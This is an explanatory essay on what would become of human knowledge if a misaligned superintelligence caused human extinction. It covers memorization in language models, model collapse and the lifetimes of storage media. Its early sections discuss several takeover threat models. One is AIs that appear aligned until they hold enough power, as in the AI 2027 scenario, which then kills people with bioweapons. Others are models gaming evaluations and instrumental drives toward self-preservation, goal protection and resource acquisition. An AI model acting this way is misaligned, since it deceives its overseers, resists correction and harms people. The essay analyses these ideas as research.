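# Would superintelligent AI remember humanity? The fate of human knowledge after an AI-driven extinction

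## The question and the background it needs

Some AI researchers and philosophers think that a future artificial intelligence could cause the death of every human being. If it did, what would happen to the things people had learned, written and made? In this scenario, everyone has died, but power stations still run the data centres that hold a large part of the world's text, photographs and scientific measurements, and the great libraries still have their books. An AI can use all of this material. It could copy it and preserve it for a billion years. It could also let the buildings decay, or take them apart to use the land, steel and electricity for something else.

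Which of these happens depends mostly on the AI's goals, and on whether they give it any reason to bother with what people left behind.

### Superintelligence and misalignment

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, not just a few. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the leading models of late 2026 are already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. But people still run the mines, ports and chip factories those models depend on, and an AI that outlived everyone would have to run them itself.

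A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from what its makers intended, in ways that matter to people. This can happen without carelessness or malice. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so what it learns to pursue may only resemble what they had in mind. Mother Jones describes an early form of this problem, in which current models have tended to put a good score on an evaluation ahead of what their designers wanted. A far more capable system might hide the difference between its goals and its makers' intentions. In AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, people voluntarily hand over control to AIs that seem aligned, and the AIs continue to seem aligned until they have enough hard power to push humanity aside.

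*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which says roughly that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is the best-known reply to the common first reaction that anything so clever would also be wise, and would see the worth of human beings or at least of their libraries. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. There are some exceptions. A very simple system cannot have very complicated motives, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that values nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. It could still be a brilliant physicist, since physics would help it build better computers.

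Moral philosophy supplies a serious objection to the thesis. If there are moral truths, and understanding them motivates people to act on them, then a superintelligence would presumably understand them and act on them too. Bostrom's first answer draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Another answer is that even if a fully rational being had to respond to moral truth, an AI might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty the response requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his own future pain in the normal way except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be an excellent planner. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealized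 theoretical agents and as physically possible ones.

The thesis is about which goals an AI could have, not how likely each one is, and Bostrom notes that a logically possible pairing of mind and goal may still be hard to build. But the thesis matters for the libraries because scientific curiosity and a taste for refined culture are among the values he lists that a superintelligence need not share with people. People keep archives for much the same reasons, so anyone who expects an AI to keep them has to show where its motive would come from.

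### Instrumental reasons

We can make some predictions about an AI without knowing its final goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it serves another goal. For example, people with different ambitions may all have an instrumental reason to earn money. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate aims would raise an AI's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

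The pi calculator has a reason to stay on, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it will compute no more digits if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a version with a different goal would work on something other than pi. Bostrom thinks protecting the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself depends little on any one machine. More computers would let the AI compute more digits, and computers take matter and energy, so it has a reason to acquire both and to develop technology that makes them easier to acquire.

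A modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each round of tests would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as testing did not set back its goal and no other action was expected to serve that goal better.

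The thesis has limits. An AI has reason to preserve itself only if its goal reaches some way into the future, so one concerned only with the next ten minutes would have little reason to survive for a century. An AI with rivals of similar power faces strategic complications that Bostrom says nobody fully understands. We can also know that an AI will seek resources without knowing how it will do so.

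### Death through indifference

An AI with these reasons could kill everyone without hating anyone. It might build mines, factories and power plants that build more of the same. This industry would need land where people live, and its fumes and waste heat would ruin air and weather that people need and machines can do without. If the growth continued into space, the AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for it. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, but an AI that places no value on people has no reason to give up even that much. It may also have a reason to act early, because people could build another superintelligence that might become a rival. In AI 2027, the robot economy expands around the remaining people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until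 the AI finds them too much of an impediment and releases biological weapons. The AI kills them deliberately, but its motive is closer to clearing a building site than to hostility. Researchers disagree about how many people an AI takeover would kill, and the outcome might be different if the AI cared even slightly about people.

Human extinction here means the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, whatever else survives. Usage varies. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that the concept is harder to define than it looks, and some writers would count worthy enough AI descendants as human. The narrow definition covers two outcomes. In extinction with replacement, humans die out and AI systems carry on as a lasting civilization. In extinction without replacement, humans die out and no AI civilization lasts, perhaps because the machines wear out faster than they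 can repair themselves. AI successors are the AI systems that remain and act after humans are gone, whether or not they deserve to be called heirs.

### Four questions that make up a scenario

Imagined aftermaths differ from one another in many details, but four questions do most of the sorting.

1. Does anything keep the records? A record is any stored information about humanity, from a book to a scan of a brain. Keeping takes more than leaving alone, because paper and disks decay.
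2. Does the AI last? This is the difference between extinction with and without replacement.
3. Does it spread? It might stay on Earth, settle the solar system, or go on to other stars and galaxies.
4. Is anyone else out there? If no other thinking beings exist, then whatever remains on Earth may be all the thought there is.

AI 2027 answers all four questions at the close of its extinction ending. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. The genomes of animals and plants are stored in a similar way, along with brain scans of the animals that have brains. The AI survives, and by 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. Its robots spread through the solar system and can go on to the rest of the galaxy. AI 2027 says there are theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for tens of millions of light years beyond the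 galaxy's edge. It also describes one remnant that fits none of the four questions well: bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, that sit in something like offices and approve of everything the AI does. A story this detailed is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but it is a useful example of how the answers can fit together.

Other combinations make equally coherent stories. Four contrasting ones, with names for later reference:

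| Scenario | Does anything keep the records? | Does the AI last? | Does it spread? | Is anyone else out there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Erasure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recluse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ruins | No | No | No | No |

Archive is close to the ending of AI 2027. In Erasure, the AI takes over every star system it can reach, and any neighbours who eventually meet it find no trace of the species that built it. In Recluse, the AI keeps a complete library on one planet, but the other thinking beings in the universe never learn of it. Ruins is the only case in which humanity goes extinct and nothing replaces it. The machines stop, the libraries decay, and there are no thinking beings anywhere. If only that last answer were different, and thinking beings did exist elsewhere, they could in principle come and excavate what was left.

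Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, but the answers are not independent. An AI that breaks down within its first century is very unlikely to settle the galaxy. For a great many final goals, instrumental reasons favour "yes" to both the second and third questions, because time and resources help an AI pursue those goals. Their effect on the first answer is much less clear, since an AI that values only the digits of pi may not have enough use for a national library to maintain it. Knowing the AI's goals would not tell us whether there are other minds in the universe.

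### Why the question seems practical in late 2026

Recent forecasts make the question of what would follow superintelligence seem less remote. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the group member with the earliest forecast for a superhuman AI researcher gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The group thinks companies are not on track to align such systems.

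Their biggest piece of evidence was a report from the research non-profit METR, which estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that most of the speed-up came from AI itself. METR said that any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that its competitor OpenAI found only a small increase using a similar measure on its own models. Most people in the circle that fears an AI takeover still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The 2027 date may well be too early, though a few years is still soon.

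The probability of extinction depends on more than when superhuman AI arrives. It also depends on disputed questions, including whether the AI would be misaligned and whether it could defeat the people trying to stop it. This report's question is what would remain of humanity if the extinction happened, however likely or unlikely that is.

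## What it would mean for an AI to remember humanity

An AI could remember humanity in some senses of the word but not others. If a library of human books outlasts humanity, records have survived, but there may be nothing that understands the books or cares who wrote them. This section distinguishes five senses of "remember".

1. Storing: records of humanity go on existing on some carrier. A carrier is the physical thing that holds a record, such as paper, a disk, or the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves.
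2. Understanding: something can work out what the records mean and use what it finds.
3. Being shaped: humanity has left lasting effects on how the AI thinks or what it wants, whether or not the AI knows where they came from.
4. Honouring: the AI treats the dead as worth remembering for their own sake, and this makes some difference to what it does.
5. Emulation: the AI runs computer copies of particular people's minds.

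### How the five come apart

An AI could store human knowledge without remembering humanity in any other sense. For example, it might copy every library onto glass plates and bury them on the Moon, perhaps because of a leftover rule against deleting data, and never look at them again.

Records can also be unreadable to the people who open them. Excavators found Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, on clay tablets around 1900, and scholars then worked on it for more than a century without deciphering it. They can understand the numerals, and they can guess at the sounds of many signs from Linear B, a related script used to write an early form of Greek. But they don't know the language, so they can't recover most of the meaning. An AI that kept all of written English wouldn't have this problem, since it would also have the dictionaries, the translations and millions of captioned pictures.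 A much later successor might be unable to read English if it inherited only a damaged fragment.

Suppose an AI that learned from human text set out to delete every record of humanity. A model's weights can hold passages of the text it learned from, so the AI would also have to delete its own weights and hand over to a successor that had never been exposed to anything human. Even then, the successor might count in tens, a habit that probably goes back to human fingers, and pursue a goal that some company's training run produced by accident. It would be carrying on something human without knowing that humans had existed.

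*The Ethics of Memory* (Margalit, 2002) defines remembering as knowing now what one knew before, without having learned it again in between. Memory is therefore knowledge from the past, but it need not be about the past. Writing in 2002, Margalit gives the example of remembering that Beijing will host the 2008 Olympics. Similarly, an AI that goes on using the calculus it picked up from human textbooks remembers something it got from humanity, but it may remember nothing about humanity. If an AI that had never heard of people dug up the glass plates on the Moon in ten thousand years and read them, it would be learning history, and would remember us only in the loose sense in which a modern historian remembers Rome.

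Honouring can also go wrong when the people being honoured never existed. Suppose an AI holds a yearly ceremony for the generation of humans who willingly handed over the Earth, when in fact it killed them. The respect might be sincere, but whether it is for anyone depends on how the AI identifies the dead. Margalit borrows the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea that a personal name picks out the same person in every possible situation, however much the facts about that person vary. Mr. Young is still Mr. Young in old age. If the AI kept people's real names, its ceremony would still be about them even if it got their lives wrong. But if it had only the description "the people who gladly stepped aside", it would be honouring nobody, because there were no such people.

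The stored brain scans in AI 2027 are records. A scan becomes an emulation only when something runs it, and whether the person would then have survived is a separate question. Running a scan might take little understanding, since a machine could in principle simulate a brain cell by cell without knowing what any of its memories were about. Emulating people also wouldn't necessarily honour them, since the machine could use thousands of them as test subjects.

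### Whether knowledge can exist without a knower

The unopened archive raises an older problem. Does it contain knowledge, or only marks that would become knowledge if somebody read them?

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that what is written in books is knowledge even if nobody reads it. *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (Popper, 1968) distinguishes three "worlds": physical objects, states of mind, and the contents of thought, which include theories, problems, arguments and whatever is in books. Popper compares these contents to a spider's web because humans produce them naturally, but he thinks they are largely independent of the people who produce them. For instance, people invented the counting numbers but had to discover which ones are prime.

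Popper argues that the contents of books are real and partly independent of any mind, and that they act on minds and, through them, on the physical world. He supports this with two thought experiments. In the first, a disaster destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's knowledge of how to make and use them, but libraries and the ability to learn from books survive. Popper thinks civilization could recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, so the ability to learn from books is useless, and civilization does not re-emerge for many millennia. The survivors know the same things in both cases, so the difference has to come from the books.

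Popper also imagines that the human race has perished and that civilized successors, perhaps animals that have become civilized or visitors from space, find our libraries. They decipher the books, which could even be tables of logarithms that a computer printed and no human ever read. For Popper, these were books all along, just as a deserted wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest, provided that somebody could in principle decipher them.

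AI successors fit easily into this story, and by Popper's standard the plates on the Moon hold human knowledge whether or not anything reads them. Linear A is less clear. If the surviving tablets contain enough clues to work out the language, they hold knowledge that no one has yet recovered. If they don't, no reader could recover the meaning, and the tablets fail Popper's condition. Greater intelligence would help only in the first case, because in the second the tablets lack the necessary information.

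Both of Popper's experiments, though, leave people alive who can learn. Extinction without replacement would produce a third case, in which the libraries survive but every possible reader dies. Civilization doesn't restart in this case either. If the contrast between Popper's two cases shows that books matter, the same reasoning shows that readers matter too. Popper could accept that, since he claims only that the contents of the books exist and are available.

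On the traditional view, knowledge requires a knower who believes something, has good grounds for it and understands what it means, and a library does none of this. Popper calls philosophers who start from this view "belief philosophers" and counts Descartes, Locke, Hume, Kant and Russell among them. Haack (2019) uses science to argue this point in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, which she wrote in 1980. Popper wants a theory of knowledge that accounts for how scientists make mistakes and build on their predecessors' work. Haack thinks his attempt to explain this purely in terms of theories and problems fails, because it is people who make mistakes and learn from each other.

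Haack prefers the approach of Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. When an experiment contradicts a theory, a scientist has to decide whether the theory is wrong or the equipment is faulty. Polanyi held that no formal rule can settle this and that the decision takes skill, part of which is hard to put into words. If he is right, we can't fully understand what scientists know without studying how they know it.

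Part of this dispute is about the meaning of the word "knowledge", which Popper himself says is unimportant as long as we keep its different senses apart. Haack distinguishes knowledge as a state someone is in from knowledge as the content of that state. It is natural to say that an unopened archive preserves the content even though nobody is in the state. Haack doesn't think the distinction settles the argument, because Popper treats the state as irrelevant to the content and Polanyi does not.

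Popper describes knowledge in the personal sense as a set of dispositions to act. An AI that could use the human engineering texts in the archive to build sound bridges would seem to have knowledge in this sense, whatever was happening inside it. Anyone who thinks that belief or understanding requires consciousness would also need evidence that the AI was conscious.

I agree with Popper that an archive of human knowledge would be worth something even if no one read it, but I also agree with Haack that the archive would not be all of human knowledge.

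 Some of what people know has never been in any archive.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people can do or judge but have not put into words, and in some cases could not. Haack observes that everything in Popper's world of contents is explicit, so tacit knowledge has no place there. An extinction would also destroy tacit knowledge first, because it exists only in living people and their habits.

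Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied laboratories that were trying to copy a newly designed laser, first in *The TEA Set* (1974) and later in the book *Changing Order* (1985). These were reputable laboratories with access to the published papers, but no scientist managed to build the laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had got a crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact and discussion, and getting it second-hand through a middleman didn't work either.

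A larger loss involved Fogbank, a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the National Nuclear Security Administration needed Fogbank again in the 2000s to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. It had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing. In 2000 the agency considered an easier substitute but rejected it, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the problems cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to develop a substitute after all.

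The batches had gone wrong because they were too pure, according to a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory described in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, by the defence news site TWZ. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new Fogbank lacked the level of impurity that the old had and the warhead needed. The agency had to change the process until the product was as impure as it used to be.

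The NNSA disputes part of this account. In a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe but acknowledged that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. GAO's findings also suggest ordinary bad management. The new factory opened about a year behind schedule, which nearly matches the delay to the warheads, and the agency did less work at the pilot plant than it had planned. So the $69 million can't be attributed entirely to missing know-how. The impurity is better evidence of that loss, because people followed the surviving records and still made the wrong material.

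The agency did eventually succeed, and the inventors of the laser built it without anyone to show them how. A superintelligence with laboratories could presumably rediscover most skills of this sort, because it could find its mistakes by testing, for example by checking whether a laser it had built worked.

Other skills involve dealing with people, such as calming a particular kind of frightened child or telling when a joke has gone too far at a village wedding. Collins came to think that much tacit knowledge belongs to whole societies. In a review of Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Taber writes that Collins sees individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society. An AI could form good hypotheses about these skills from novels, films and recorded conversation, and today's models already do a fair job of it. After an extinction, though, nobody would be left whose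 reactions could correct its mistakes.

### Remembering and caring

Even an AI that recovered all of this might not care about any of it. Margalit's book grew out of a newspaper story about an army colonel who, in an interview, couldn't recall the name of one of his soldiers. The soldier had died by friendly fire years earlier, when the colonel commanded a small unit. Readers were furious, and Margalit thinks they took the lapse as a sign that the colonel had not cared about the young man.

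Margalit argues that memory is part of what caring is. If I care about Mira and remember her, I cannot forget her and still care for her. But we also remember people we don't care about, and we remember people we hate particularly well. It is also possible to care about someone without remembering them. Someone whose mother disappeared when they were a baby may remember nothing of her and still search for her desperately.

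If an AI that once knew about humanity let all of that knowledge go, this would be strong evidence that it did not care, but keeping everything would be very weak evidence that it did. Margalit points out that a good commander may learn his soldiers' first names because it keeps up morale, which helps in battle. He calls this instrumental care. An AI could likewise know every name in every census only because the information served some other goal.

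Whether remembering someone honours them depends on what one recalls as well as why. Margalit says the colonel could have made up for forgetting the soldier's name by describing him, but a description such as "He had a huge red dripping nose" would have made things worse. An AI that kept complete records of humanity but classified it as a failed predecessor would fail to honour it in much the same way.

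Margalit's account of the duty to remember is about human beings, and it would have to be extended to cover an AI. He distinguishes thick relations, which we have with family, friends and compatriots and which rest on a shared past, from thin relations, which we have with people simply because they are human. Duties to remember belong mostly to thick relations, but he says morality also requires us to remember gross crimes against humanity, especially ones that attack the very idea of a shared humanity. An AI isn't related to us even thinly in his sense. Someone could still argue that growing out of human writing amounts to a shared past, or that killing everybody is the clearest possible case of such a crime. Even if one of these arguments is sound, an AI might not act on it if its goals gave it no reason to.

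Part of the fear of erasure is older than AI. Margalit finds in the Hebrew Bible the idea of a double killing, in which to "blot out the name" of a man is to kill him and destroy the memory of him. He then asks whether you would rather have a great work of yours survive anonymously or have your name survive without any of your works. The Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno was sure that everyone would choose the name. Margalit would not choose the name himself, and he doesn't claim to know what his readers would choose.

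An AI civilization might use human mathematics for a billion years without knowing where it came from, or it might keep a record that we existed but have no use for anything we did. People who hope that an AI would remember us may be hoping for either one, and an argument that it would keep using our knowledge wouldn't reassure someone who wanted it to know who we were.

Any argument about whether an AI would remember humanity can be tested by asking which of the five senses it establishes. If storing data takes few resources, that supports only storing. If an AI would want to study people, as the one in AI 2027 apparently does, that supports storing and understanding, and perhaps emulation if it learns more by running the scans. Today's models learn from human text, which supports being shaped. An argument for honouring has to be based on what the AI values. The test also applies to pessimistic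 arguments. An AI with no use for libraries may well let them rot, but it could still be shaped by humanity, for example by counting in tens.

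## What holds human knowledge now, and how long it would last

Remembering humanity in any of these senses requires a store of information, and two important kinds already exist. Physical archives, from library shelves to data centres, hold the text, pictures and measurements themselves. The weights of AI models hold what the models learned from that material, which is a lot of general knowledge and a small part of the actual text. The weights are stored as a file on a disk, so they can't outlast the disk unless something copies them.

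### How text gets into a model's weights

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts each weight to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. Most of these adjustments reinforce patterns that many passages share, such as how English verbs work or which city is the capital of France. But if a passage appears often enough, the adjustments also give the model a strong tendency to reproduce it exactly.

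A language model holds a memorized passage only as a tendency to follow certain words with certain others, so nobody could find the passage by looking through the weights. Researchers extract it by giving the model the beginning and checking whether it continues correctly. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a test of this kind on two open models. The models reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage about 1 percent of the time if it occurred only once in the training data, and nearly half the time if it occurred ten times or more, though only 26 of the test passages were that common.

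### How much fits

Counting the passages a model reproduces can mislead, because a model can produce the right words without having stored them. For example, a model that correctly completes "two plus two equals" may have learned to add. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates "unintended memorization", which is what a model retains about a particular dataset, from what the model has learned about language and the world in general.

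They measure the difference by compression. If a model predicts a text well, a compression program can use those predictions to store the text in fewer bits. A model has memorized a text to the extent that it shortens the text further than a reference model, which knows only the general patterns, already could:

memorization of *x* = *H*(*x* | reference) − *H*(*x* | reference and trained model)

Here *H* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the text *x*, given whatever stands after the bar.

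To find out how much a model could hold in total, the researchers trained small models on random strings. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and a string of 64 tokens carried 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorized them. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, or weights. Each model memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the model's size, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing every weight at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision did not increase how much the models memorized.

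Other researchers have reported different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test on another small model. *Linger and Lose* (2026) gives 3.0 to 3.3 bits for models with 10 and 25 million parameters, and a little less for one with 50 million. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used made-up biographies instead of random strings, had earlier estimated about 2 bits. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so applying any of the figures to a leading model is an extrapolation.

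With that warning, a model with a trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 0.45 terabytes. A training text of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token, takes up 60 terabytes, so the weights could hold about 0.75 percent of it. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the share would be under 0.2 percent. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) estimates that some 30 million books, at two megabytes each, would also take up 60 terabytes. At that size, 0.45 terabytes could hold about 225,000 books.

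The percentage is only a rough guide. The 60 terabytes are raw text, most of which is predictable to anyone who knows the language, while the 3.6 bits measure only information that can't be predicted from general patterns. If a good language model could compress the raw text to a tenth of its size, the distinctive part would be 6 terabytes, and the weights could hold up to 7.5 percent of that.

A real model would probably hold less than its limit. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they retained less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. When the training set was large enough and had its duplicates removed, a model could complete passages from it no more often than passages it had never seen.

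So the 3.6 bits measure how much particular detail a model can retain, not the general patterns that account for most of its usefulness. A model that couldn't recite a page of any cookbook might still be able to explain how to make bread. In the terms used earlier, the memorized details are stored records, while learning the general patterns means being shaped by humanity and perhaps understanding it.

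### Which books and which people

Models memorize unevenly, which averages hide. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). Every ten characters through each book, they took a 100-token passage, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

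One in a thousand is a high threshold for an exact match of 50 tokens. A model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. The researchers also ran the test on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Most of the models had memorized hardly anything from most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, though only about 0.6 percent of passages taken at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The extractable share was about 49 percent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and under half a percent for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it was about 12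 percent, rising to nearly 80 percent when the researchers supplied 800 tokens of lead-in instead of 50.

Cooper and colleagues then generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book using only its first few words and the chapter headings. The copy scored 0.992 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, also recovered long stretches of some books from commercial models.

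The pattern is much the same for facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small museum opened, from anything else it has learned. Even if it can narrow the date to a span of 500 years, its weights must still store about 9 bits to give the exact year. Li tested models of many sizes on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Bigger models recalled more obscure facts, but newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, despite being much better at reasoning. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

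Nearly everyone who has ever lived left less of a trace in print than that computer scientist. Models also store rarer facts less efficiently. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored facts that appeared 100 times in training at only half the density of facts that appeared 1,000 times. In the small models tested in *Linger and Lose*, rounding the weights very coarsely to save space erased most of the facts about individual people but preserved general sentence patterns. An AI that kept an old model in this compressed form might therefore lose most of the model's information about individuals.

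The weights of today's models are therefore a poor way to fulfil Unamuno's wish for his name to survive. They would preserve bestsellers, scripture, famous speeches and the lives of a few well-known people, along with a very good record of what human writing is like.

### When models learn from other models

After an extinction, nobody would write new human text. AI successors might train each new model partly or wholly on what earlier models wrote, which can cause more rare material to be lost with each generation.

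*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) named this process model collapse. Its main cause is sampling. Suppose one document in every 1,000 describes a certain village custom, and a model writes 1,000 documents for its successor to learn from. Even if the model has learned the proportions perfectly, the chance that none of its documents mentions the custom is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the successor never learns of the custom and can't pass it on. Rare material is lost first, while common material survives for a long time. If the process runs long enough, the models produce almost the same thing over and over.

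The researchers tried this with a small language model and a set of Wikipedia articles, training each generation on the previous one's output. They gave the models a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The original model wrote something garbled but still about churches. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers instead mixed in a random 10 percent of the original articles at every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

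The main reply built on that second result. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most of the alarming experiments discarded the old data at each step. They trained chains of small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data, which still included the original stories.

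They also proved a version of this for a much simpler model, which fits a straight line to noisy data. If new data replace old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, without limit. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65, so the total error always stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error.

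Keeping the originals doesn't always save everything. In a test with photographs of faces, accumulating the data greatly slowed the decline, but later models stopped producing some minor details, such as glasses. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports a less hopeful theoretical result, that collapse generally persists as long as synthetic data remain a fixed share of the mix. The disagreement is partly over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for a model doing worse than it would have with the same amount of purely real data. Both can be right, in which case keeping the originals would stop the decline but leave models permanently worse than if all their data were real.

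Work from the past year has mostly examined the conditions under which collapse occurs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even when data accumulate, the proofs of safety depend on technical assumptions that might not hold. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) accepts that accumulation prevents complete collapse, and tries to forecast the chance that rare material falls below a set fraction of its original share. This is closer to the danger for human records, since an AI could remain fluent and capable for ever while losing its knowledge of village customs. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that filtering discards rare material and speeds up collapse when the standard for good data comes from a narrow sample.

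The number of different models matters too. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, ran groups of one, two, four and sixteen small models for ten rounds, training each group on its own pooled output. A single model did best at first, but a group of four did best over all ten rounds. A lone model's collapse was worse when the model was larger. It is very uncertain whether these results would carry over to far more capable systems, but if they did, a world with one dominant AI would preserve rare knowledge less well than a world with many AIs.

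There is little sign of collapse in practice so far. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the variety of claims in models' answers has generally been increasing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no visible harm from one round of training on text that a model had rephrased, although textbooks written by a model did produce some symptoms of collapse. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models that did about as well as others of their size after training only on machine-written text, nearly 80 billion tokens of it. Almost all of that text, however, elaborated on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The models largely lacked knowledge that was missing from those articles, and they lagged well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

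Model collapse comes from retraining, not copying. A computer that checks for errors can copy a file a million times without changing a bit. An AI that kept the original 60 terabytes of text, or even the weights of an early model, could go back to them at any time. The loss would become permanent only if the AI deleted the originals and relied on what its successors had learned, which it might do once it no longer needed human text for training.

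### Disks, paper and glass

The originals have to be stored on a physical medium. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) surveys long-lasting media, and the lifetimes in the table for microfilm, M-disks, nickel, ceramic and glass come from that survey. The figures for hard disks, tape and paper are common rules of thumb, and the figure for the Voyager record is the usually quoted estimate.

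| Carrier | Rough lifetime | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | 5 to 10 years | Ordinary use |
| Magnetic tape | 10 to 30 years | Cool, dry storage |
| Paper | Decades if acidic, centuries if not | Dry and away from light |
| Microfilm | 500 to 1,000 years | A vault on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen |
| M-disk (a glass-coated Blu-ray disk) | 1,000 years | Makers' claim |
| Rosetta Disk (text engraved in nickel) | 10,000 years | On Earth |
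| Ceramic tablet | 1 million years | An Austrian salt mine |
| Voyager record (gold-plated copper) | 1 billion years or more | Interstellar space |
| Laser-etched glass | 13 billion years | Makers' claim, at 190°C |

The lifetimes of a thousand years for an M-disk and 13 billion years for the glass are estimates. Engineers typically make such estimates by heating samples, measuring how fast they degrade, and calculating how long the same damage would take at a lower temperature. This method is little help in predicting damage from earthquakes, floods or drops.

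The carriers that hold most of the world's data are at the top of the table, where lifetimes are shortest. Data centres replace disks as they fail, so the lifetime of any one disk hardly matters while there are people, or an AI, to replace it. But if the people died and the machines then stopped, as in the Ruins scenario, most of the digital record would probably be unreadable within a few decades, while the paper in a dry library would last centuries longer.

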